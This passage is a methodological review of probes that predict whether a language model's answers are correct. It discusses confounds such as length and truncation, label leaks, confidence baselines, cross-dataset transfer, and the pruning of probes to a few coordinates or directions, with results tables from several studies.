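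A classifier trained only on answer length can test whether length explains a probe's performance. Cho and colleagues found that one reached an AUROC of 0.54, far below their probes, and that balancing the lengths of correct and incorrect answers lowered the probe's score by 1.3 percent. They also wrote five paraphrases of each answer, and a probe reached 0.926 on paraphrases it had not seen. This mainly rules out dependence on exact wording. They conclude that it rules out the answer's plausibility as an explanation, but that goes too far because a misconception is still familiar when paraphrased.

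Token limits can create the same problem. Jan Kirin found a severe case while preparing *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a study of a model called Ouro. An early test stopped each GSM8K solution at 224 tokens, and 60.6 percent counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2 percent of the solutions that reached a readable answer were correct. The early test had marked 747 of 2,400 solutions wrong although they were right. A probe trained on such labels can succeed by predicting which solutions will be long. To check for this, researchers can count how many failures hit the limit, then raise the limit and relabel.

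### Output confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its output already contains a measure of confidence. Another measure, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True" when it is shown an answer and asked whether the answer is correct. If these measures predict errors as well as a probe does, the probe adds little in practice.

How much probes outperform output-based measures depends on the questions. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues found that output-based measures had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64 across four models, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for probes. Models can produce the misconceptions in TruthfulQA with high confidence. On three datasets with more ordinary questions, the output-based measure P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B, and a simple classifier on the activations scored 0.91 to 0.97.

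Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal remains after controlling for confidence. The target was the model's loss at each token of Wikipedia text. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the loss from two controls: the probability of the model's most likely next token, and the overall size of the activation.
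2. Label a token 1 if its loss is higher than the regression predicts, and 0 otherwise.
3. Train a linear probe on these labels at one layer.
4. On new text, convert the probe scores, losses and controls to ranks. Remove from the scores and the losses whatever the controls predict, then correlate what is left.

In symbols, the last step is:

ρ_partial = corr(r_s, r_ℓ), where r_x = x − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀx

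Here x is the list of ranked probe scores s or ranked losses ℓ, and C contains the ranked controls and a column of ones. The vector r_x holds the residuals from an ordinary regression of x on the controls.

In the smallest GPT-2, the correlation between probe score and loss was 0.514 without controls and 0.289 with them. Over 14 models, the controls removed 60.3 percent of the correlation on average. Carmichael then added a third control, the prediction of a small neural network trained on the final layer's activations. The remaining correlation reflects information that this small network could not recover from those activations.

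| Model | Controlling for confidence | Also controlling for the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.300 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.137 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia 1.4B (deduplicated data) | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |
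| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |

Carmichael treats values up to 0.15 as too low to use, and the last five models fall in that range. Their signal is weak but not zero. For Pythia 1.4B, the probe scored 0.106, higher than all ten probes trained on shuffled labels. The three weak Pythia models all have 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and no other Pythia model tested has either, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of layer count and head count. Training also matters, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same activation size, but they score 0.313 and 0.093.

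These results do not carry over directly to the correctness of answers. A high loss can mean only that the text was hard to predict, and a fluent falsehood may contain no surprising tokens. On the fluent falsehoods in TruthfulQA, the Wikipedia-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57 in three models. When they flagged 20 percent of cases on three question-answering datasets, they usually caught 11 to 13 percent of the errors that confidence had missed. But a random ranking would also catch some of those errors, because it flags different cases than confidence does. On Wikipedia text, it would have caught 13.0 percent, compared with 14.9 percent for the GPT-2 probe. Carmichael did not calculate the random figure for question answering, so the probes may have done no better than chance there.

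Llama 3.2 3B has the weakest signal in the table, but it had the largest lead over question features in Kazei's study and the highest TruthfulQA score of the 11 models Cho and colleagues tested. The studies used different targets, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Kazei's baselines also left out output confidence, which may account for part of Llama's lead.

### Leaks in the data

A probe applied to a model's reasoning may be reading an answer already in the text. Kirin first tested Ouro just before the line that begins "FINAL ANSWER". An audit then showed that 56 percent of 1,557 answers to logic questions had already stated the correct conclusion by that point. High scores there might come from checking a stated answer rather than predicting one.

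The GSM8K version also leaked the label through the position where the text was cut. To hide the answer, the procedure cut the text before the first appearance of the correct number, but wrong solutions often never contain that number, so the cut's position depended on whether the solution was correct. Kirin instead cut every answer at 48 tokens and dropped those that had already stated a conclusion. This was the longest cut at which at least three quarters of the training answers had not stated one, and Kirin chose it without looking at which answers were correct.

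Related examples in both the training and test sets can also inflate a probe's measured accuracy. Kirin reports that an earlier probe for ranking finished answers picked a best candidate 66.9 percent of the time. Some mathematics items had accidentally shared identification numbers and ended up in both sets. After 195 of them were removed, the figure was 62.7 percent. In another early experiment, a scorer compared two answers. Their order was random in training, but the better answer always came first in testing. The scorer learned to favour the first position, so it looked more accurate than it was. Testing both orders exposes this bias. A score of the form w·(h_A − h_B), with no constant term, prevents it because swapping the answers only reverses the sign.

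### Predicting success after 48 tokens

With these leaks closed, Kirin had Ouro-RLTT, a version with 2.6 billion parameters, generate four new answers to each question. The questions give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Their difficulty depends largely on how many rules a proof requires.

On the first 599 questions, the probe did far better than a baseline that used the average and minimum log-probability of the 48 tokens but no features of the question. Two such features, the number of proof steps and the length of the prompt, reached an AUROC of 0.686 by themselves, compared with 0.758 for the probe.

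Kirin ran the difficulty check after seeing the result, so a second test used 1,164 new questions and an analysis that Kirin fixed in advance. Its stronger baseline used six question features: prompt length, number of proof steps, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. The correct option is not known for a new question, but including it is a fair control because a probe may be able to detect it. In the first set, a separate probe often recovered the correct option even from attempts that went on to give a wrong one. If the model fails more often on questions whose answer is "unknown", a probe can predict failure by detecting that answer.

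| Test | Baseline | Activations | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, token confidence only | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second set, token confidence only | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second set, with question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| GSM8K, with problem features, 96 tokens | 0.620 | 0.632 | 0.678 | 0.059 (−0.039 to 0.156) |
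| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, with question features, 32 tokens | 0.689 | 0.653 | 0.709 | 0.021 (−0.034 to 0.076) |

In the first two rows, the combined probe scores the same as the activations alone because Kirin compressed all the inputs together, which left the two confidence features with almost no weight among more than 24,000 numbers. In the later rows, Kirin compressed the activations first and then added the other features, so part of the change from 0.153 to 0.053 may come from this difference in method.

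The gain of 0.053 is also fragile. When Kirin reran the analysis with 31 different ways of dividing the questions into folds, the interval excluded zero in 16 of them. The second set had only 59 incorrect answers among the 735 used for testing.

Even if taken at face value, a gain of 0.053 is consistent with the activations holding information mostly separate from the question features, so it does not show that the rest of the probe's signal is difficulty. When two scores are independent and normally distributed within each class, the r² of their combination is the sum of their r² values, where AUROC = Φ(r/√2). The baseline and activation AUROCs of 0.681 and 0.683 each correspond to an r of about 0.67, so if the scores were independent, combining them would give an AUROC of roughly 0.75. The observed 0.734 is not far below that, although the interval is also consistent with the activations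 adding nothing.

Comparing answers to the same question avoids this ambiguity. In 73 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to a held-out question, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74 percent of the time (interval 64 to 83), compared with 52 percent for the baseline. Something other than difficulty therefore distinguishes the answers by the 48th token.

Kirin found that how early each answer reaches its conclusion is a likely candidate for what the probe detects. This was tested on a larger group of 237 pairs, which included the training questions, but each question was scored by a probe that had not seen it. In 78 percent of the pairs, the incorrect answer stated its conclusion before the correct one did. The probe was right on 76 percent of the pairs with that order and on only 52 percent of the others. It may be detecting reasoning that will end too soon, which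 is a narrower property than correctness.

The visible text contains much of this information too. A simple word-count classifier, trained on the prompt and the same 48 tokens, got 75 percent of the 73 pairs right. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same text, got 72 percent. Across different questions in the second set, DeBERTa had an AUROC of 0.701, against 0.683 for the probe. On the first set, DeBERTa reached 0.770, but after Kirin relabelled each answer by the first conclusion stated in it, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe rose to 0.777. Kirin trained DeBERTa with a single random seed, so its results may be unstable. If a text classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no longer evidence of hidden knowledge, but the model might still use the information in its activations.

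The result has not yet replicated on another task or another version of Ouro. On 2,000 GSM8K problems, the probe got 53 percent of 253 same-question pairs right (interval 45 to 61). On Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it got 57 percent of 102 pairs right (interval 46 to 67). Both intervals include chance but leave room for a modest effect. In most of the attempts Kirin read, the second model was also still adding invented options to the question at the 32-token cutoff, so it had done little reasoning by then.

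### What the score is good for

One practical use is abstention, in which a system returns only its most trustworthy answers. To test this, Kirin used the probe that reads everything before the final-answer line. That text may already state the answer, which is acceptable here because the aim is to judge finished work. Among 614 logic answers, keeping the 70 percent with the highest probe scores gave 92.6 percent accuracy, or about 32 errors in 430 accepted answers. Keeping the same number ranked by surface features, such as length and token confidence, gave 88.4 percent accuracy, or about 50 errors.

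The 48-token probe was less useful for this, because agreement among four finished answers to the same question is already a strong sign of correctness. Kirin built a baseline from agreement, length, confidence and question features. Adding the probe changed the average error rate by only 0.0004 on the logic questions, with an interval that included zero. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.69 among answers that all the other samples agreed with, but only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong. Its main advantage is that it is available before the answers are finished.

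Choosing the best of four finished answers did not clearly need activations. On 39 questions with both correct and incorrect answers, a probe chose correctly 34 times and a selector that used only surface features 35 times, compared with about 23 expected from random choice. Most of the groups contained an answer with no readable conclusion, and avoiding that answer was often enough to choose correctly. Kirin then resampled until all four answers had a conclusion. On 32 such questions, the probe chose correctly 27 times and the surface-feature selector 24 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Kirin also tried to steer the model with related directions, but this did not improve the model's answers.

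### Finding where the reasoning failed

A probe that detects wrong answers might also be expected to find the step that caused the failure. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt and measured how often it reached the right answer. This gave them three kinds of failure:

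- In a capability gap, the success rate never rose above 10 percent, even from the start.
- In a single-step failure, it was above 10 percent at some point, then fell to 10 percent or lower after a particular step and stayed there.
- In a near miss, restarting could still succeed at a rate above 10 percent from the last point tested.

Subhnil and colleagues' correctness probe was a small transformer that read the activations from step to step, which made it more flexible than a linear probe. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked or reversed its work. They had decided in advance that a probe must beat the text classifier by at least 0.05 to count as using information in the activations, and theirs did not. After they removed the effects of five variables, including trace length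 and problem difficulty, the probe's AUROC was 0.729 for the smaller model and 0.722 for the larger.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe assigned a success probability of at least 0.5 to 81 percent of single-step failures and 47 percent of near misses. Wrong attempts were a minority in these data, so even a well-calibrated probe would give many of them a probability above 0.5. That does not explain the difference between the two kinds of failure, which remained after controlling for length, difficulty, answer position and the initial chance of success. A second probe, trained on the restart results, ranked the two kinds in the opposite order. Its design also differed in several other ways, so the training labels may not be the only cause of the reversal.

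Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes locate the failing step better than a rule that uses only the length of the attempt. Failing steps tend to come late, at a median of 70 percent of the way through for the smaller model, so the rule always places the failure at a fixed fraction of the length. It came within two steps of the failing step in 46.9 percent of cases. A probe trained to find the step averaged 46.3 percent and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five of these probes beat the rule by 2.6 points, but only under one of two training schemes.

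These numbers do not show that the activations lack the information. The labels came from only 4 to 16 restarts per point, so they may mark many of the failing steps in slightly the wrong place. In addition, the activation stored for the final step came from an earlier step in about half of the attempts.

### Moving a probe to another dataset

A probe that relies on the peculiarities of one dataset should fail on others. In "No Answer Needed", a direction learned from trivia questions worked on other factual topics but not on GSM8K. Cho and colleagues found much weaker transfer from TruthfulQA to science questions (SciQ), commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) and claims to verify (FEVER), using supplied answers throughout. They then trained on three of the four datasets at a time and tested on the fourth.

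| Model | Tested on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA to the others | Joint training to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.750 | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |

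Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on the other datasets. Joint training raised this to 0.73 to 0.91 for the five larger models but barely helped the GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models all have fewer than one billion parameters and no instruction training, while the other five have had instruction training, so either size or instruction training could explain the difference.

The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. Cho and colleagues argue that each dataset has its own direction and that joint training finds one that works for several. But joint training also adds ordinary questions to a training set that had contained only misconceptions. A probe trained on commonsense questions alone might transfer to science questions just as well, and comparing it with the jointly trained probe would show whether combining datasets matters.

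The TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on a fifth dataset, HaluEval, which Cho and colleagues left out of the averages because its format is so different. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the TruthfulQA one (absolute cosine 0.08). But the TruthfulQA direction still separated HaluEval's right and wrong answers in at least one model, with the sign reversed, because flipping the verdicts of a probe that scored 0.18 would give 0.82. The two datasets may share some surface property that goes with correct answers in one and incorrect answers in the other.

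Weak transfer limits what an ablation can show. A direction fitted to TruthfulQA may carry almost no information about correctness on science questions. If a model still answers science questions well after researchers delete that direction, it may have kept a different correctness signal that the deletion did not remove.

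## Reducing the probe to a few coordinates or a few directions

A probe trained on a residual stream of 5,120 coordinates normally has 5,120 non-zero weights, which is too many to examine one at a time in an ablation. Researchers therefore try to shrink the probe first, either by dropping coordinates until only a few remain (probe pruning) or by projecting the activations onto a few directions. Neither method changes the model. If the smaller probe still predicts the label well, the remaining coordinates or directions are enough for prediction, and a later ablation can remove them specifically.

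### Choosing coordinates

The thorough way to find the best five coordinates would be to train a probe on every possible set of five. With 4,096 coordinates there are about 10¹⁶ such sets, so researchers use shortcuts:

1. Rank by weight. Train a probe on all the coordinates, sort them by |wᵢ|, and keep the top k.
2. Rank by weight times standard deviation. Do the same with |wᵢ|σᵢ, where σᵢ is how much coordinate i varies across the examples.
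3. Use an L1 penalty. Train the probe with λ Σ|wᵢ| in place of the L2 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero, and keep the coordinates whose weights are not zero.
4. Remove greedily. Drop the coordinate whose removal does the least harm, then the next, and stop when the score falls below a set limit.

The first two methods can give very different rankings. Suppose a probe has four coordinates:

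| Coordinate | Weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 100 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Ranking by raw weight puts A last, so A is removed first. But a typical change in A moves the score by 2.0, twice as much as a typical change in B. If the four coordinates vary independently, A accounts for 71 percent of the variance of the score, and D for almost none. This matters in practice because trained models have outlier coordinates. Standardising the coordinates before training makes ranking by weight the same as ranking by typical effect on the score, since every standard deviation is then 1.

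The L1 penalty produces exact zeros because it pushes a weight toward zero equally hard however small the weight is. If a single weight w has loss (w − a)²/2 without a penalty, its best value is a. Adding λw² changes the best value to a/(1 + 2λ), which is smaller but never zero. Adding λ|w| changes it to a − λ when a is larger than λ, and to zero when a lies between −λ and λ.

Dropping inputs can also reduce overfitting. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports two probes trained on 900 prompts to predict whether a request needs a tool. A dense probe with 94,720 inputs had an AUROC of 0.9998 on its training data and 0.880 on new prompts, while a sparse probe with 151 inputs reached 0.934 on the new prompts. The probes take inputs from different parts of the model, so sparsity may not explain the whole difference.

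When two coordinates carry nearly the same information, an L1 probe tends to keep one and drop the other, and a small change in the data can reverse the choice. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports this instability for supplied answers, some correct and some hallucinated, from three datasets and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. An L1 procedure chose 200 coordinates, about 5 percent of the total, and a probe on those kept 98.3 percent of the full AUROC (about 96 percent when measured above chance). But only 4 of the top 20 coordinates recurred across training folds.

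### Sparse probing

Researchers had used probes to rank individual units for some years before Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied probes with at most k non-zero weights in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They looked for more than 100 properties of text, such as whether a passage is Python code, in seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. By varying k, they could see whether one neuron was enough to detect a property or several were needed. Some properties, including Python code, seemed to have a dedicated neuron in the middle layers. Early layers more often detected specific word pairs through combinations of neurons that each responded to many unrelated things.

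Gurnee and colleagues added two selection methods to the usual rankings. In adaptive thresholding, they removed coordinates from the probe in stages and retrained it after each cut, so that each new ranking reflected the coordinates still present. In optimal sparse probing, an algorithm selects k inputs and proves that no other set of k fits the training data better, which is feasible only for small k. Before using either method, they discarded the neurons whose average activations differed least between the two classes, so the proof covers only the remaining neurons.

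They probed neurons inside the MLPs and left out the residual stream because its axes are in theory arbitrary. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which is a reason to expect individual neurons to carry meaning.

They also tested whether single neurons detect compound words such as "social security" better than random mixtures of neurons do. They made the mixtures by multiplying the activations by a random matrix, then compared the 50 best mixtures with the 50 best neurons. The neurons did better. The same test would be valuable for residual-stream coordinates. If the best coordinates predict correctness no better than the best random mixtures, a short list of coordinates is only one of many arbitrary ways to describe the signal.

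### Frozen and refitted probes

After choosing which coordinates to keep, a researcher can freeze the old weights and set the other inputs to zero, or train a new probe on the coordinates that remain. The results can differ a lot. Suppose an activation has three coordinates:

h₁ = s + a + e

h₂ = a

h₃ = s + b

Here s is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, and a, b and e are independent noise with standard deviations of 2, 1 and 0.5. Coordinate 2 carries no information about correctness, but subtracting it from coordinate 1 removes most of the noise in coordinate 1. The formula S⁻¹δ gives the best weights, (4, −4, 1). The table shows the AUROC after dropping coordinates.

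| Coordinates kept | Old weights | Refitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

When only coordinates 2 and 3 are kept, the original probe scores near chance because its weights still subtract four times the noise in coordinate 2, even though coordinate 1 is gone. A probe refitted to these two coordinates ignores coordinate 2 and scores 0.76. Freezing the weights therefore tests what that particular probe depends on, while refitting tests what information the coordinates hold.

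The example also shows why greedy removal can miss the best set. It drops coordinate 3 first because that does the least harm (0.92), then drops coordinate 2, which leaves only coordinate 1 (0.63). Coordinate 3 would have been the best single coordinate to keep.

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), an early study of grammatical probes, tested its ranking of neurons by keeping the top, bottom or a random 20 percent in a trained classifier and zeroing the rest. It then retrained classifiers on small sets of top neurons, and these matched or sometimes beat the full classifier.

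Zeroing a coordinate can also shift the probe's scores. If the coordinate averages 5 and has a weight of 0.4, setting it to zero lowers every score by about 2. A constant shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, but it can push many cases across a fixed cut-off. Setting the coordinate to its average value instead avoids the shift.

### A halting probe cut to 107 coordinates

Aviss (2026), in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, pruned a probe from 5,376 coordinates to 107. The underlying model is a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 27B that can run through its layers several times before producing each token. Extra passes correct some answers and make others wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, the model got 101 right with one pass per token. Someone who knew the answers could have raised this to 121 by stopping the model, on each question, at the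 first number of passes that gave the right answer, up to four.

The probe decides when to stop. It reads layer 15 at the first token of the answer and predicts whether one more pass would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. This label is narrower than correctness. Using the probe, the model got 117 questions right. It never changed a correct answer to a wrong one by continuing, but it stopped too early on four questions that it would have answered correctly with more passes.

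Aviss trained the probe on 357 examples from the 121 questions that the model could solve at some depth. The other 77 questions were wrong at every depth, so all 117 correct answers came from questions in the training set. The probe is also not linear. The version that Aviss analysed is a small neural network with 64 hidden units (a later version with 10 did equally well):

score = Σⱼ vⱼ f(uⱼ·h + cⱼ) + b

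where f is a smooth nonlinear function. The pruning had three steps:

1. Rank each coordinate i by Σⱼ |vⱼ||uⱼᵢ|, the total size of the weights on the paths from that coordinate to the score.
2. Keep the top K coordinates, set the others to zero in the frozen probe's input, and look for the smallest K that gives exactly the original result.
3. Starting from that set, zero the coordinates one at a time, lowest-ranked first. Leave a coordinate at zero if the result stays exactly the same, and restore it otherwise.

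The second step gave these results:

| Coordinates kept | Correct answers | Spoiled by continuing | Stopped too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 115 | 2 | 4 |
| 750 | 115 | 2 | 4 |
| 761 | 117 | 0 | 4 |
| 775 | 117 | 0 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 117 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,500 | 99 | 22 | 0 |
| 5,376 | 117 | 0 | 4 |

The probe did far worse with 1,500 coordinates than with 761, although the larger set contains the smaller one. Aviss attributes the drop to calibration, arguing that the coordinates ranked 1,000 to 1,500 shift the score and that the set lacks the lower-ranked coordinates that would cancel the shift. The probe spoiled 22 answers and never stopped too early, which fits this explanation if the shift pushed most scores below the cut-off for stopping. The probe may still have ranked the cases well. Its AUROC at 1,500 coordinates, or its result with a new cut-off, would show whether it did.

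The collapse also undermines the claim that 761 is the minimum. Aviss found that number by binary search between 750 and 775, which is reliable only if adding coordinates never makes the result worse. The results for 750 and 761 coordinates differ by only two questions.

Greedy removal then eliminated 654 of the 761 coordinates. The paper calls the remaining 107 "essential", but only the frozen probe needs them, once the other coordinates are gone, to reproduce exactly the same counts on these questions. A different removal order could leave a different set because, as Aviss notes, a coordinate became critical only after earlier removals had used up the probe's slack. Ranking coordinates by weight also ignored how much each one varies, and it predicted survival poorly, since 21 of the 107 came from ranks 500 to 761. The model kept all 5,376 coordinates throughout, so the experiment can't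 show whether the model needs any of them.

Aviss also trained a linear probe on the 107 coordinates, and with it the model got 115 questions right. Aviss held out each of the 48 questions on which the probe should stop at some point, retrained the probe without it, and checked the probe's decision on that question. The linear probe was right on 39 of the 48, compared with 29 for the nonlinear probe on all 5,376 coordinates. But Aviss had used all 48 questions to choose the 107 coordinates, so each held-out question had already influenced the choice. A fair test would repeat the whole pruning procedure without the held-out question.

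The linear probe may also signal a stop more often in general. The nonlinear probe signals a stop in 37 percent of all cases, so it would get about 18 of the 48 right by chance. If the p-value reported for the linear probe comes from the same test, it implies a stop rate of about 53 percent, which would get about 25 right by chance. After subtracting these chance results, the linear probe's advantage shrinks from ten questions to about three.

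The nonlinear probe's result of 29 out of 48 does not depend on the pruning and is some evidence of a real signal. But Aviss chose layer 15 partly because it passed this test, and the three other layers tested the same way failed.

### Random coordinates as a control

A probe can do well on a small set of coordinates without those coordinates being special. Suppose that correct answers raise every coordinate by g standard deviations, and that the noise in any two coordinates has a correlation of ρ. The sum of k coordinates then separates the class averages by kg, and its variance within a class is k + k(k − 1)ρ. The squared separation relative to the noise is:

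r² = kg² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, r² levels off at g²/ρ. With g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the AUROC is 0.64 for one coordinate, 0.79 for ten, 0.85 for fifty and 0.87 for all 4,096. Every set of fifty coordinates does equally well. A researcher could prune the probe to fifty coordinates, but deleting those fifty from the model would leave 4,046 others with the same information.

The natural control is to draw random sets of the same size, train a new probe on each, and compare the results with those from the selected set. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, did this with the MLP neurons of four models that answered medical questions. They trained the probe on activations from one layer at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the answer would be wrong. They ranked the neurons by how well each one predicted errors on its own. The top-ranked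 neurons clearly beat random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and the difference disappeared by about 300 neurons.

| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 |

In all four models, probes trained on 500 random neurons did better than probes trained on the whole layer, probably because a probe with more inputs overfits more easily. So an improvement after pruning doesn't show that the procedure found the right inputs, since pruning at random can bring the same improvement.

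Earlier papers report similar results. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* found that random neurons were quite accurate on some tasks, including a complex grammatical one. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) compares random neurons in pre-trained networks, including the image classifier ResNet-50, with the same number of principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). Small sets of random neurons did worse, but sets larger than about 20 percent of the layer did almost as well. A large enough random set captures most of the variation that any set of the same number of dimensions could.

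Lee and colleagues report that probing 100 random residual-stream coordinates gave an AUROC of 0.840, compared with about 0.936 for the 200 they selected with an L1 procedure. The selected set is twice as large, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from selection. Aviss gives no figure for 107 random coordinates, so we can't tell whether the 107 coordinates Aviss kept are special or whether many other sets would work equally well.

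The matching control for a subspace is a set of random directions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a version that uses a random matrix to compress each activation to 64 numbers before it reaches the probe. If the noise were equal in all directions, a random k-dimensional projection of d coordinates would keep only k/d of r² on average, so going from 4,096 coordinates to 64 would lower an AUROC of 0.92 to about 0.57. Vankadaru and colleagues found that low-dimensional random projections kept most of their probe's performance, which suggests that the signal lies largely along directions in which the activations vary a lot. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* also includes a control with shuffled training labels. This control is useful after any kind of selection, because if the full procedure still scores above chance on new data, there is a leak.

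### Choosing directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variance without using the labels. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) trains probes on the top 1, 5, 20 and 50 components per layer and compares them with probes trained on the full activation. The main weakness of PCA is that topic or length may cause most of the variance, and the top components can then miss correctness altogether.

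Partial least squares (PLS) uses the labels to choose the directions:

1. Find the direction whose scores have the largest covariance with the label.
2. Subtract from the activations everything that those scores predict.
3. Repeat on what remains until there are k directions.
4. Train a classifier on the k scores.

With a yes-or-no label, the first PLS direction is the difference of means. Write n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of correct and incorrect examples, n for their total, and h̄ and ȳ for the overall averages. The covariance of the activations with the label is proportional to

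Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) = (n₁n₀/n)(μ₁ − μ₀)

so the direction with the largest covariance is μ₁ − μ₀, or δ. Cho and colleagues list both methods separately, and their AUROCs agree to three decimals in all nine models that appear in both lists.

The second PLS direction is a combination of δ and Sδ, where S is the covariance matrix, because the subtraction in step 2 removes a multiple of Sδ. In the earlier example of two coordinates with correlated noise, one PLS direction gives 0.76, the same as the difference of means, and adding a second raises this to 0.88, the best possible. The class averages still differ along only one direction, so a second PLS direction doesn't have to represent a second aspect of correctness and may just help the classifier remove noise from the first.

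Lee and colleagues measured how much this matters by averaging over their nine combinations of model and dataset:

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| Difference of means plus four other directions | 0.891 |
| Two PLS directions | 0.910 |
| Difference of means with a stabilised covariance correction | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.952 |

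The covariance correction uses the S⁻¹δ formula with an estimate of S shrunk towards a simpler matrix to reduce noise. It closes about 73 percent of the gap between the difference of means and the best probe. So most of the full probe's gain comes from handling noise better, which requires many coordinates. PLS beat variance-based directions in both comparisons that Lee and colleagues report, by 0.131 in one and only 0.012 in the other.

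A probe sometimes needs only one direction. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a single direction separated reasoning prompts from factual-recall prompts as well as a 1,024-coordinate probe did, to four decimal places, on 400 examples. The paper limits this claim to that dataset. The two probes would also match if the task were so easy that neither made any errors.

Researchers can also choose directions by intervention. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) uses distributed alignment search to learn six dimensions per layer, then trains a logistic probe on the projections. The search looks for a subspace whose contents, when swapped between two examples, also swap the outcome. The paper chose six after a preliminary sweep and cites earlier evidence that correctness takes few dimensions, so the choice adds little independent support for that view.

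### The dimension sweep in "The Confidence Manifold"

Cho and colleagues ran the widest test of how many directions a correctness probe needs. They gave 11 models TruthfulQA questions with supplied right and wrong answers, saved the last-token activation, and trained probes on 1 to 32 PLS directions. No question appeared in both the training and test folds. The last column gives the AUROC of their ordinary L2 probe on all coordinates.

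| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 32 | All coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.758 | 0.746 | 0.720 | 0.621 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.747 | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.778 | 0.763 | 0.676 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.750 | 0.784 | 0.791 | 0.769 | 0.741 | 0.673 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.847 | 0.886 | 0.892 | 0.893 | 0.878 | 0.813 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.810 | 0.91 |
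| Gemma 2 2B | 0.817 | 0.846 | 0.861 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.751 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.887 | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.919 | 0.910 | 0.881 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.828 | 0.882 | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.890 | 0.843 | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.899 | 0.902 | 0.899 | 0.849 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.92 |
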